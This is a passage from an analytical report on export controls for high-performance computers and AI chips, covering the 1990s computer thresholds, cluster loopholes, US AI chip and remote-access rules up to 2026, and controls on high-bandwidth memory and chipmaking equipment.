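| January 2001 | 85,000 | Licences for countries such as China and Russia |
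| January 2002 | 190,000 | Licences for countries such as China, India and Russia |

The 1994 figures come from a rule by the Bureau of Export Administration (1994) and governed something slightly different from the later ones, so the table doesn't show a continuous series. Still, the figures in the last three rows rise almost sevenfold in 17 months. The missile regime's impulse figure did not change over a much longer period.

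GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) shows how the government arrived at its threshold of 28,000 MTOPS. Manufacturers expected to sell an eight-processor computer rated at 26,000 MTOPS widely in early 2001. Officials considered mass-market machines uncontrollable, so they set the threshold slightly above that rating. Their reasoning did not refer to any weapon, whereas the drafters of the missile list derived their controls from a warhead and a distance.

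GAO found the justification inadequate on every point the law required. The president's report discussed foreign sales of single computers but did not acknowledge what buyers could achieve by connecting several. It covered 22 of the 172 known military uses, although 47 of the 172 fell between the old civilian limit of 20,000 MTOPS and the new one. It did not assess how any particular use would affect US security. The officials responsible told GAO that they lacked the resources to do their own review and had drawn on 3 of the study's 10 categories of use.

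The Defense Department replied that military work benefiting from fast computers was "almost ubiquitous" and that much of it could run on almost any computer. The Commerce Department added that the best countermeasure was to keep American forces supplied with good computer technology. If the Defense Department was right, its argument not only supports a higher threshold but also implies that, for much military work, no speed limit could separate dangerous computers from ordinary ones.

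GAO repeated its criticism after each of the next two increases. GAO's *Export Controls* (2001) noted that the government now recognised that connected computers would spread, but had still not addressed all the military uses. *Export Controls* (2002) called for a more thorough analysis of the move to 190,000 MTOPS.

### Clusters of ordinary computers

GAO's most serious objection was that the controls applied to single machines. A buyer could exceed the threshold by connecting many uncontrolled computers into a cluster. A Commerce Department advisory committee reported in May 1999 that people had built clusters of up to about 70,000 MTOPS from readily available parts. Lawrence Livermore, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, confirmed the figure in February 2000. This capacity was two and a half times the limit announced six months later.

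Clusters had already reached countries subject to the controls. GAO printed a photograph of one at a research centre in India. Another Indian computing facility, which the Commerce Department had listed as an unacceptable risk for weapons programmes, advertised a design that joined workstations with commercial links. Livermore's analysts warned that ignoring clusters "leads to a false sense of security".

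None of the component entries stopped this. A personal computer is not specially designed to combine its performance with others, so it fell outside the assembly entry. The link entry excluded ordinary network cards. Under the scoring rules, computers on a local area network did not count as one machine, however many there were.

Defenders of the controls could answer that a cluster's total score is a poor guide to what it can do. A cluster handles work well if it splits into independent pieces, such as trying different keys against an encrypted message. It handles tightly coupled problems less well. In a simulation of an explosion, for example, each processor calculates what happens in one small region of space, then sits idle until it receives the results from neighbouring regions that it needs to calculate the next moment.

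A hypothetical case shows how much the links can matter. Each processor spends 20 milliseconds calculating a step, then has to exchange 1 megabyte with its neighbours.

| Link | Time to exchange 1 megabyte | Share of time spent calculating |
|---|---|---|
| Office network at 12.5 Mbyte/s | 80 milliseconds | 20% |
| 80 Mbyte/s, the 1998 control limit | 12.5 milliseconds | 62% |
| 1,250 Mbyte/s, the 2001 control limit | 0.8 milliseconds | 96% |

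Adding computers does not solve the office cluster's problem, because each one would have less to calculate but would still have to wait for its neighbours. For work like this, controlling fast links made technical sense even after processors had become impossible to control. Officials at Los Alamos, another weapons laboratory, raised a second difficulty when they told GAO that clusters were harder to run than to build. Without a manufacturer's software, staff had to schedule hundreds of jobs and move the data between machines by hand.

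But this reply has limits. In the example, the office cluster still finishes, though it takes about five times as long as the machine with the fastest links. That delay is often acceptable in a weapons programme that lasts for years. The Los Alamos officials also said that people in countries such as China and India had the expertise to build clusters, and that builders they were in contact with were solving the same types of technical problem as the American laboratories. Fast links were also becoming ordinary products, which is presumably why the limit rose so far in 2001.

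GAO collected a dozen ideas for replacing or repairing the controls. One was to require a licence for computers with at least a set number of processors, such as eight. Another was to rate a computer by its performance with every processor slot filled, so that a buyer could not avoid the controls by importing a half-empty machine and adding processors later. A third was to use devices to monitor exported computers, but buyers might tamper with the devices, and officials said that even working ones could not show what a computer was being used for. Most of the dozen ideas did not address clusters.

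Two proposals would have updated the threshold automatically, by tying it either to a multiple of the performance of the fastest mass-produced chip or to the performance of the computer at a given rank on the public list of the world's 500 fastest. Either would have saved officials from negotiating a new figure every few months. One US official objected that the first proposal, which depended on chip sales, had no basis in national security. An index keeps the controlled share of the market roughly constant, even if weapons work needs no more computing than it did ten years earlier.

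### Adjusted peak performance

Governments eventually replaced CTP but took no action on clusters. CTP had become hard to calculate, sometimes required a manufacturer's secrets, and gave results that experts disputed. It also overstated the performance of computers built from mass-market processors relative to vector supercomputers, whose processors apply one instruction to a whole row of numbers at once. The United States and Japan proposed a simpler formula in 2005, and Wassenaar members accepted it unanimously. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) added it to American rules that April.

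The new measure, adjusted peak performance (APP), counts only arithmetic on numbers of 64 bits or more. An exporter takes each processor's peak rate in trillions of operations per second, multiplies it by 0.9 for a vector processor or 0.3 for any other, and adds up the results to get a total in weighted teraflops (WT). The weights reflect the share of peak speed that each type of processor achieved in practice on relevant work.

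The Bureau of Industry and Security's *A Practitioner's Guide to Adjusted Peak Performance* (2006) works through an AMD Opteron processor that runs at 2.6 billion cycles per second and performs two operations per cycle. Its peak rate is 0.0052 trillion operations per second, and multiplying by 0.3 gives 0.00156 WT. The Cray XT3 supercomputer joins thousands of these processors with Cray's own network. A 4,096-processor system scores 4,096 × 0.00156, or about 6.4 WT, far above the 0.75 WT threshold at the time.

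The guide also scores a cluster of ordinary servers, each with four processors of the same speed, on an Ethernet network. The cluster scores 0.00624 WT, the same as a single server, no matter how many servers it has. A cluster of 1,024 servers has the same number of processors as the large Cray but about a thousandth of its score.

That gap is defensible only if Cray's network makes a very large difference, which is harder to believe because the guide exempts not only Ethernet but also the faster InfiniBand and Myrinet. The exemption depends on whether a network is a common industry standard, not on its speed. APP therefore separated special-order supercomputers from goods anyone could buy, which was its stated purpose, but it did not identify every computer capable of tightly coupled work.

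By December 2012, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Control List* (2012) had dropped the speed test for microprocessors, and its microprocessor entry covered chips made from compound semiconductors, which are materials other than plain silicon. The computer threshold had risen from 0.75 WT to 3.0 WT, and the assembly and link entries remained.

In 2026 the US list still has an entry for digital computers, electronic assemblies and related equipment, according to the reference page *Classification Details*. APP also remains in use, but it is a poor measure of AI hardware. A processor that cannot do 64-bit arithmetic has an APP of zero, however fast it does the 16-bit and 8-bit calculations common in AI training. The US controls on AI chips since 2022 measure performance differently.

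## US controls on AI chips and clusters since 2022

The computer controls of the 1990s failed largely because buyers could join many permitted machines into a cluster. AI developers have to use clusters, since a single H100 at 40% utilisation would need about 800 years to perform 10²⁵ FLOP. A useful chip entry therefore has to account for what many chips can do together. The US Commerce Department has tried several ways of doing this since 2022, starting with the speed of a chip's links and most recently counting the processing rate that a data centre provides to Chinese customers.

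### October 2022: speed, space and links

The rule that the Bureau of Industry and Security released on 7 October 2022 had both a system threshold and a component entry. The system threshold covered supercomputers, defined as computing systems with a peak of at least 100 petaflops on 64-bit numbers, or 200 petaflops on 32-bit numbers, within 41,600 cubic feet. (One petaflop is a thousand trillion operations per second.) An exporter who knew that chips were going into such a machine in China needed a licence, even if the chips were too slow to fall under the new chip entry.

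The volume limit addressed clusters, which the scoring rules of the 1990s had ignored. The 2022 definition adds up a system's performance within about 1,180 cubic metres, about the size of a hall 20 metres square and 3 metres high. A cluster in one machine room can therefore meet the definition even if it uses an ordinary commercial network, but desktop computers spread across a company's offices do not.

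The amount of computing that fits in the permitted space grows every year. An H100 peaks at about 67 trillion 64-bit operations per second, so about 1,500 of them reach 100 petaflops. They fit into fewer than 190 servers, which fill only a fraction of the space, so the volume limit now excludes very little. Like adjusted peak performance, the definition of a supercomputer also ignores the 16-bit and 8-bit arithmetic that AI developers mostly use, so a cluster of chips that could do only that arithmetic would never meet it.

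The chip entry had two conditions, and a chip needed a licence only if it met both:

- a processing rate of at least 4,800, on a measure almost identical to what the 2023 rule calls TPP
- links able to move at least 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s) to and from other chips, not counting memory.

Both figures nearly match those of Nvidia's A100, released in 2020, which has a TPP of 4,992 and links of exactly 600 GB/s. The drafters probably started from this chip instead of working back from the supercomputer threshold, because that threshold gives no figure for a chip. Enough chips of any type that does 64-bit arithmetic can reach 100 petaflops. In 2022 officials set the limit just below a leading product to catch it, whereas in the 1990s they had set it just above a mass-market product to exempt it.

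### Nvidia slows the links

When a chip entry joins two conditions with "and", a designer can avoid it by missing either one. Nvidia chose to reduce link speed, which hurt performance less for its customers than reducing the processing rate would have. For the Chinese market, it made the A800 by cutting the A100's links from 600 to 400 GB/s, and the H800 by cutting the H100's from 900 to 400. Both kept their full TPP. The H800 therefore had more than three times the listed processing rate but needed no licence under the chip entry.

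To estimate the effect of the slower links, suppose each chip in a training run calculates for 10 milliseconds and then has to exchange 2 gigabytes with its neighbours before it can continue. At 900 GB/s the exchange takes 2.2 milliseconds and the chip spends 82% of its time calculating. At 400 GB/s it takes 5 milliseconds and the share falls to 67%. A developer could make up the difference with about 23% more chips. Good software reduces the delay by sending some of the data while the chip is still calculating.

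CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, quotes the Commerce Department's judgment that chips designed to fall below the 2022 limits could "provide nearly comparable AI model training capability". Nvidia's H800 was one such chip. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, later trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s in about two months, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024).

The 600 GB/s condition made engineering sense because training on many chips requires fast links. But developers did not need links that fast. A chip at 400 GB/s was worse, though not by enough to deter buyers.

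### October 2023: performance per square millimetre

The department could have lowered the link figure to 300 GB/s, and Nvidia could then have made a chip with 299. Instead it dropped the link condition. Since October 2023 a chip for data centres has needed a full licence if it has either:

- a TPP of 4,800 or more
- a TPP of 1,600 or more and a performance density of 5.92 or more.

Performance density is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. The area includes all logic made with non-planar transistors, which usually means a 16-nanometre process or better, but excludes stacked memory.

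The rule's stated reason for the density condition was that a buyer could otherwise purchase a larger number of smaller chips which, "if combined, would be equally powerful as restricted chips", as quoted in Export Compliance Daily's *New China Chip Controls Designed to Target Loopholes, Will Be Continually Updated*. An official told reporters that the worry was "chiplet workarounds", in which a buyer combines smaller chips.

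Lowering the TPP limit to 1,600 for every chip would have been the simplest response. CSET thinks officials probably wanted that figure but found that on its own it would cover discontinued data-centre chips and gaming chips. Adding a density threshold excludes the older chips. For example, Nvidia's V100, from 2017, has a TPP of about 2,000 and an area of 815 square millimetres, so its density is only about 2.5.

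Six Nvidia chips show how the two rules differ for exports to China.

| Chip | TPP | Links to other chips | Density | October 2022 chip entry | October 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 GB/s | 6.0 | Licence | Licence |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 GB/s | 6.0 | No licence | Licence |
| H100 | 15,824 | 900 GB/s | 19.4 | Licence | Licence |
| H800 | 15,824 | 400 GB/s | 19.4 | No licence | Licence |
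| V100 | About 2,000 | 300 GB/s | 2.5 | No licence | No licence |
| RTX 4090 (gaming) | 5,285 | No dedicated links | 8.7 | No licence | Expedited licence |

The A800 and H800 both exceed 4,800, so dropping the link condition was enough to cover them. The density condition targeted chips that companies might later design to evade the new rule.

The performance density limits force designers to use more silicon to avoid the controls at a given level of performance. A chip with a total processing performance (TPP) just under 4,800 has to cover about 810 square millimetres to keep its density below 5.92, which makes it almost the size of an H100 with less than a third of the performance. It would still fall into a less strict tier, for which exporters to China must apply at least 25 days before shipment. To leave that tier too, the designer would have to spread the same performance over about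 3,000 square millimetres, nearly the area of four H100s. Such large, low-density chips are expensive to make and use a lot of power.

A chip with a TPP below 1,600 needs no licence under this entry at any density, and ten chips just under that limit have roughly the same total TPP as one H100. The rule counts everything on a circuit board as one item, so a board with two chips of 1,500 TPP has a TPP of 3,000 and needs a licence if the chips are dense enough. It does not add up TPP across boards, so buyers can still put each chip on its own board, connect the boards by cable and train a model across all of them.

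The department acknowledged this when it described chips in the lighter tier as less powerful but usable for training large AI systems "by a sufficiently well-resourced actor". The figures in the entry therefore raise the cost of a cluster without limiting its size. The added cost matters less to buyers with large budgets, such as governments and large technology companies.

Both figures are also still based on the A100, whose density is about 6.0. Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, said the department would update the rules "at least annually". That is much more often than the missile regime updates its rules, and it reflects how quickly chip designers respond. Nvidia soon designed another chip for China, the H20, around the 2023 figures.

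### Gaming chips and general-purpose processors

The RTX 4090 has a higher TPP than the A100 but gets lighter treatment because Nvidia sells it for games. The 2023 rule distinguishes chips "designed or marketed" for data centres from other chips. Officials and lawyers judge this by features such as a high-bandwidth connection socket, and by the maker's press releases and data sheets. The test is close to the missile regime's "designed or modified", with marketing added. It is based on the maker's intended use, which differs from that of a buyer who installs gaming chips in a server.

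Still, it keeps millions of consumer products out of the full licensing system, which the processing rate alone could not do. Gaming chips also lack the fast links of data-centre chips, so a large cluster of them would spend much of its time waiting for data. The link condition that the department dropped would have separated gaming chips from data-centre chips quite well.

The entry works less well for CPUs, the general-purpose processors found in every server. Chip designers have begun adding matrix-multiplication units to CPUs so that customers can run AI models without a separate accelerator. In an analysis drawing on more than 900 AI chip products, CSET found that Tesla's D1 and three versions of Tachyum's Prodigy processor might need a full licence for China. Thirteen of Intel's Xeon processors appeared to fall in the lighter tier. The department probably did not mean to cover any of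 these chips, since its list of intended chip types omits CPUs.

It is not even clear how to score a CPU. Makers of AI chips advertise trillions of operations per second, but makers of CPUs seldom do, so an exporter has to multiply the number of cores by the operations each performs per cycle and by the number of cycles per second. A CPU runs at a base speed and can run faster for a while. Take a hypothetical processor with 64 cores, each performing 2,048 8-bit operations per cycle, on 1,500 square millimetres of silicon:

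- At a base speed of 1.9 billion cycles per second, its TPP is about 1,990 and its density 1.3, so it needs no licence.
- At a boosted speed of 2.9 billion, its TPP is about 3,040 and its density 2.0, which puts it in the lighter tier.

The rule requires the highest rate theoretically possible, which suggests using the boosted speed. CSET did so where it could, but found that the department had given no guidance on which speed to use.

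One argument for continuing to control these processors is that a Chinese company could run its finished models on CPUs and free its scarce AI chips for training new ones. The arguments against are that, as far as CSET's researchers knew, developers used CPUs mainly to run models rather than train them, and that Intel earned 27% of its 2023 revenue in China. Intel could also avoid the control by disabling the new units, much as Nvidia reduced the bandwidth of its chips' links. CSET expected a growing share of CPUs to cross the limits as they improved, as ordinary computers did in the 1990s.

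Foundries, which manufacture chips to other companies' designs, also cannot read TPP or performance density from a design file, so they mostly rely on the customer's word. The 2023 rule therefore directed them to investigate further if a design had more than 50 billion transistors and would use high-bandwidth memory. Few CPUs use that memory, so most do not trigger this check.

### The AI Diffusion Rule: quotas and model weights

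The chip entry determines which chips need a licence but does not limit how many a buyer may have. In its last days, in January 2025, the Biden administration tried to add such limits through the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. It would have required licences for advanced chips almost worldwide, with exceptions for close allies and quotas for most other countries.

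The quotas used aggregate TPP, the sum over all the chips. Most countries would have had 790 million TPP each for 2025 to 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. Small orders would have been exempt up to an annual limit, but a shipment of 3,200,000 TPP or more (about 200 H100s) would have required advance notice, according to a law-firm summary on JD Supra. The department's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* described the danger as the spread of the most advanced models and the "largest clusters at any given time". That standard changes over time, as would the computer threshold under the 1990s proposal to tie it to a rank on the list of the fastest machines. The department declined to set quotas for later years because technology and security needs were changing.

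The rule also added an entry for model weights, the numbers that training produces, covering unpublished models trained with 10²⁶ FLOP or more. Unusually, the threshold for this control was training compute itself. At 40% utilisation, 50,000 H100s perform 10²⁶ FLOP in about two months. A country that put its whole quota into one cluster could have trained at home the kind of model whose weights it would have needed a licence to import.

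The quota could still have constrained a country's AI development. A country with 50,000 chips for all its companies would probably not devote all of them to one model, and it would have fallen well behind developers with several times as many. But the department evidently did not derive the quota from the training figure.

The rule never took practical effect. The Trump administration announced in May 2025, after protests from industry and allied governments, that it would not enforce the rule. The department formally rescinded most of it, including the entry for model weights, only in November 2026. The idea of adding up TPP survived in a different form, as did the idea of capping totals. Licence conditions for Nvidia's H200, published in the Federal Register in January 2026, cap shipments to China and Macau at half the volume that US customers receive.

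### November 2026: a limit on what a data centre provides

A Chinese company that could not import H100s could still rent them. The Commerce Department had advised in 2009 that providing computing capacity over a network was not an export, and it repeated this in 2014, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The 2023 rule required Chinese companies to get a licence to buy listed chips for their own foreign data centres, but not to rent chips in data centres owned by others.

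The gap became a scandal in November 2026. According to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), investigators suspected Megaspeed, a Singapore company, of diverting Nvidia chips to China, and the company also provided computing power to Chinese customers from data centres in Southeast Asia. The House of Representatives had already passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access.

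The new rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November. The Commerce Department issued it, but the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote and directed it, according to the bureau's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). An exporter now needs a licence to send listed chips and servers anywhere in the world if it knows they are bound for a data centre that will provide a "significant" volume of computing to a company headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The rule also covers computing provided to such a company's foreign subsidiaries.

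"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client note from the law firm Morrison Foerster, an operator can exceed this limit at one data centre or across "linked data centres", which are sites networked to share resources and operate as a single unit. The rule also applies to chips already abroad if an operator starts to use them for such customers. It covers AI chips and the computers that contain them but excludes high-bandwidth memory sold separately.

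Of the chip rules in force, this is the first to measure a cluster's computing power in a way that suits AI. The 2022 supercomputer definition counts only 64-bit and 32-bit arithmetic, and only within a fixed physical volume. Aggregate TPP uses whichever number format gives the highest score and can include linked sites hundreds of kilometres apart.

#### What 12,000,000 TPP can train

Dividing by an H100's 15,824 gives about 758 chips. If they run at 40% utilisation for 90 days, the training compute is:

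758 × 989 × 10¹² FLOP/s × 0.4 × 7,776,000 seconds ≈ 2.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

A customer who is willing to wait longer can reach a higher total.

| Training compute | Time on 758 H100s at 40% utilisation |
|---|---|
| 2.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 90 days |
| 10²⁵ FLOP, the figure in EU law | About 13 months |
| 10²⁶ FLOP, the figure in the rescinded model-weights entry | More than 10 years |

DeepSeek reported that training V3, a leading Chinese model when it came out, took about 2.8 million H800-hours. That would take about five months on 758 chips. A Chinese customer could therefore lawfully train a model of that size using a data centre just below the limit, but could not train one that needed 10²⁶ FLOP in any useful time.

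These figures assume 16-bit arithmetic. With 8-bit numbers, a developer within the same TPP limit reaches 10²⁵ FLOP in about six and a half months. However, a limit set in TPP does not loosen as chips improve. Nvidia's newer B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, so 333 of them reach 12,000,000. Under a limit of 758 chips, the permitted processing rate could have doubled with a single new generation.

#### The reason for the figure

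The rule's stated aim is to keep listed chips out of data centres at a "computing power level that can be used for training or running" advanced models, which could help with weapons, spying and cyberattacks. The 12,000,000 TPP threshold can't be derived from this aim alone, because a drafter would first have to decide how large a model counts as advanced and how long its training may take. For example, a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days would require about 3,250 H100s, or 51 million TPP, and a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in the same time would require ten times as many.

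The case for a figure as low as 12,000,000 depends on the word "running", because a company needs far fewer chips to run a finished model than to train it, and 758 H100s can serve a great many users. A margin also makes sense if officials expect some evasion, much as the missile regime set its impulse figure below what a typical rocket needs. But the low limit covers more ordinary business. A Chinese carmaker or drug company could plausibly rent 800 chips for work unrelated to advanced general-purpose models.

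The rule deals with one such business by exempting "commercial recommender systems", the software that picks products for shoppers or posts for users of social media. The same chips can also train a language model, so the exemption depends on what the customer does with them. If a customer switches from recommendations to training a language model, the operator needs a licence for the new use, so it has to be able to detect the switch.

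Morrison Foerster names the threshold and the method of adding up sites as key issues for companies to raise in public comments, due by 19 January 2027. One question is whether an operator must add together the computing it provides to different customers. The rule's background section describes access for "an entity" headquartered in a listed country, while the law firm describes what a data centre provides to "companies". Ten customers with 100 H100s each would be over the limit together, but far below it if each counts separately.

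#### Renting from several providers

A larger gap arises when a developer splits its rentals among providers. For example, a Chinese developer could rent 700 H100s from each of five unrelated companies in different countries. Each company would provide about 11 million TPP, which is below the limit. Pakistan's piecemeal purchases for its centrifuge plant worked in much the same way.

The linked-sites rule might still apply if the developer connected all five sites to train one model, since the sites would then be sharing work over a network. But an exporter needs a licence only if it knows of the prohibited use, and the developer would have connected the sites itself. To discover the link, the five providers would have to compare customer lists, which competitors rarely do.

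The distance between sites gives some protection, because chips in different countries exchange data much more slowly than chips in one building. Training a single model across all five sites would leave the chips idle for much of the time. The developer could avoid this problem by using each site for a different job, such as testing ideas at one, generating training data at another and running finished models at the rest. The per-site limit would then restrict the company's largest training run much more than its total research.

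#### How much difference the rule could make

Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, includes a strict-enforcement scenario in which the United States polices remote access, stops smuggling and withdraws licences for the H200. It estimates that the computing capacity installed in the United States in 2027 would then be 12 times what Chinese companies can use, instead of 6 times. The estimate combines all three measures, so it does not show the effect of the 12,000,000 limit alone.

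In the same scenario, the main uncertainty by 2030 is China's own chip production. The American lead grows to 17 times if Chinese factories struggle and falls to 5 times if they do well. A control-list entry for American chips is much less effective when a buyer can get enough chips elsewhere, as the missile regime's members found with North Korean rockets.

The rule also requires licences for listed chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which the government considers likely routes for diversion. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if they meet reporting requirements. The licence requirement applies regardless of cluster size, because chips diverted from a small data centre in Malaysia can be added to a large one in China.

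### China's draft list

On 16 October 2026, China's commerce ministry proposed export restrictions on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve computing clusters (AsiaOne, October 2026, *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*). Until the final list takes effect, exporters of the listed technologies must register in advance, according to *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (ChinaTalk, October 2026). The draft would cover a company that deploys a restricted model on computers abroad, but not one that lets foreign customers use the model through a website or app. By contrast, the US rule of November 2026 treats remote use of chips much like delivery of them.

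The list is not final, so it is unclear whether a numerical threshold will decide which cluster technology needs a licence. A threshold would be harder to apply here than in the American rules, which use TPP to measure hardware. This list covers technology, and a method for connecting 1,000 chips may work just as well for 10,000.

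## Memory and chipmaking equipment as controlled inputs

TPP measures how fast a chip can calculate but not how fast memory can supply it with data. Leading chips calculate so quickly that they often spend most of their time waiting for data. Since December 2024 the United States has therefore controlled high-bandwidth memory (HBM) as a separate item and extended its controls on the machines that make memory and processors.

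### The H20: slow arithmetic, fast memory

Nvidia made the H20 in response to the October 2023 limits. The chip performs 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of 2,368, about 15% of an H100's. The lighter licensing tier begins at 2,400 for a chip of its density, so the H20 fell just outside it. The limits did not cover memory, and Nvidia gave the H20 96 GB of HBM with a bandwidth of 4,000 GB/s, compared with 80 GB and 3,350 GB/s for the standard H100.

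Memory matters most when a trained model generates an answer. A language model first processes the whole question at once, in a stage called prefill, which takes a lot of arithmetic. It then generates the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, in a stage called decode. For each token, the chip has to fetch the model's parameters from memory again.

Suppose a model has 70 billion parameters of 8 bits each, or 70 GB, and needs two operations per parameter for each token. The chip can read the parameters and calculate at the same time, so the slower of the two determines how long each token takes.

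| Time per token | H100 | H20 |
|---|---|---|
| Reading 70 GB from memory | 20.9 milliseconds | 17.5 milliseconds |
| Arithmetic for one user | 0.07 milliseconds | 0.47 milliseconds |
| Arithmetic for 300 users at once | 21 milliseconds | 142 milliseconds |

With one user, the H100's arithmetic units are idle more than 99% of the time, and the H20 is 19% faster because of its memory. In April 2025 the think tank IFP put the H20's advantage in running models at about 20%. The advantage depends on how many people the chip serves at once, because one reading of the parameters can serve them all. In this example the H100 overtakes the H20 at about 44 users. (The example ignores the working notes that a model keeps for each user, which also take up memory.)

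Training resembles the case with many users. The chip processes thousands of tokens each time it reads the parameters, so arithmetic speed is the limit and an H100 does the work of nearly seven H20s. Chinese companies had ordered about 1.3 million H20s by April 2025, which is equivalent to about 195,000 H100s by TPP but about 1.5 million by memory bandwidth.

But running models has become part of developing them. In reinforcement learning, a model generates many attempts at a problem, and the developer adjusts its parameters to favour the attempts that score well. Developers also use finished models to write training data for new ones. IFP argued that the chip rules were written when running models mattered little to developing them, and proposed controlling memory bandwidth as well as TPP and performance density.

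IFP also argued that the supercomputer rule already prohibited the H20 orders. By its count, about 2,700 H20s reach 200 petaflops on 32-bit numbers, so the buyers of 1.3 million chips would have needed some 500 separate data centres to stay below the limit. IFP used the H20's rate of 74 trillion operations per second in TF32, a format that keeps fewer digits than ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. At the ordinary 32-bit rate of 44 trillion, the limit would be about 4,500 chips. An order of 1.3 million is suspicious at either rate, and Nvidia soon disclosed that the US government considered the exports a violation. The government allowed sales again later that year.

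### The HBM entry of December 2024

A Chinese company that cannot buy an advanced AI chip can try to make one, but it needs memory to put beside the processor. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), almost all advanced chips for AI data centres contain high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and Chinese designs relied on imported HBM. The rule added a control entry for HBM to slow China's efforts to make these chips.

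The entry covers memory with a bandwidth density (the bandwidth of the stack or package divided by its area) above 2 GB/s per square millimetre. Every HBM stack in production at the time exceeded this. A typical stack of HBM3, the generation used in the H100, delivers 819 GB/s from about 110 square millimetres, or more than 7 GB/s per square millimetre. A modern graphics memory chip reaches only about 0.7. The threshold is therefore well below HBM and well above ordinary memory, a clearer separation than most of the processor thresholds achieve.

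Limiting bandwidth density also prevents an easy evasion. If the entry limited bandwidth per stack, a designer could use more and smaller stacks "at little additional cost". If a stack is split in two, each new stack has half the bandwidth and half the area, so the density stays the same.

An exception covers less capable HBM, below 3.3 GB/s per square millimetre. It lets American and allied suppliers send HBM to packaging plants in China, where workers attach it to processors, under conditions meant to keep count of every stack:

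- The chip's designer must buy the HBM directly, and the supplier must ship it straight to the packaging plant.
- The finished chip generally has to stay below the TPP and performance density limits.
- If a plant outside American or allied ownership does the work, it must return the finished chips to the supplier, who counts the HBM inside. The supplier has to resolve any discrepancy above 1% before shipping more, or report it within 60 days.

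Even a well-drawn control entry does little to restrict buyers who have already stockpiled the item. According to IFP, news of the plan to control memory leaked nearly six months before the rule. The research group Epoch AI estimates that Chinese firms stockpiled about 13 million memory stacks in the last months of 2024.

The other concerns HBM that a manufacturer has joined to a processor. The entry excludes it because TPP and performance density govern the finished chip. In early 2025, a Chinese company therefore needed a licence to import a loose stack of HBM, but not to import an H20 containing several stacks. The missile regime makes a similar exception for sensitive parts that nobody can remove, and a buyer cannot move an H20's memory to a Chinese processor. But an H20 is useful as it is, so the exclusion makes sense only if the limits on TPP and performance density are right.

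### The January 2026 limits for the H200

In January 2026 the US government used memory bandwidth to judge a complete chip. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) lets officials consider exports to China case by case, instead of presuming a refusal, if a chip has a TPP below 21,000 and total memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s. The total includes HBM and any separate memory chips, so memory still counts if a designer moves it elsewhere on the board.

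| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth | Eligible for case-by-case review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 | 15,824 | 4,800 GB/s | Yes |
| AMD MI325X | About 20,900 | 6,000 GB/s | Yes |
| Nvidia B200 | About 36,000 | About 8,000 GB/s | No |

The table strongly suggests that the limits were set to fit existing products. AMD's chip is less than 1% below the TPP limit, and the next Nvidia generation is far above both limits. The rule names the H200 and the MI325X as examples but gives no calculation that starts from a model, a training run or a military use. *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026), a Bureau of Industry and Security press release, says the rule followed President Trump's announcement on 8 December 2025 that the United States would let approved Chinese customers buy the H200.

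The rule's general aim is to keep the buyer's computing capabilities from exceeding "the capabilities or supply capacity of the United States". This standard concerns two countries' total computing, so no limit on a single chip can ensure that it is met. The conditions on quantity address it more directly. Besides capping sales to China at half of US shipments, the rule requires the exporter to show that those sales will not delay American orders or take up factory capacity that American customers need. An American laboratory must also test samples from each shipment to confirm that the chips match their stated TPP, memory bandwidth and interconnect bandwidth.

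*A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) cites an estimate that the cap would allow just under 1 million H200s, more than twice the number of comparable chips that Chinese factories were expected to make that year. About 32,500 H200s at 40% utilisation can perform 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days. A country with a million of them could do 30 such training runs at once, so the cap cannot have been derived from a 10²⁶ FLOP limit on training. Tang and Tran conclude that the US government has not decided whether it wants to limit China's capability, slow its progress or only influence how it develops.

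The bandwidth limit could still be useful against a future chip with modest arithmetic performance and very fast memory. But as a condition for lenient review, it doesn't affect chips that need no licence. A designer could stay below the 2023 limits on TPP and performance density, as Nvidia did with the H20, and add memory faster than 6,500 GB/s without triggering the chip entry. IFP's proposal to make bandwidth a control threshold in its own right would close that gap.

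### From the chip to the factory

Factories need different equipment for different generations of chip. The American rules define an "advanced-node" chip and then control equipment according to whether a factory needs it to make one. Under two of the definition's three branches, processors qualify if they use non-planar transistors or a process of 16/14 nanometres or below, and flash storage qualifies at 128 layers or more.

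The third branch covers DRAM, the working memory from which manufacturers build HBM. Until December 2024 it applied to DRAM with a half-pitch of 18 nanometres or less, meaning half the distance between neighbouring lines in the chip's repeating pattern. Manufacturers could fit more memory into the same area by rearranging the cells or stacking chips, without making the lines any finer. The December 2024 rule replaced this test with two others, and a chip that meets either one is advanced:

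- each memory cell occupies less than 0.0019 square micrometres
- the chip or stack stores more than 0.288 gigabits per square millimetre.

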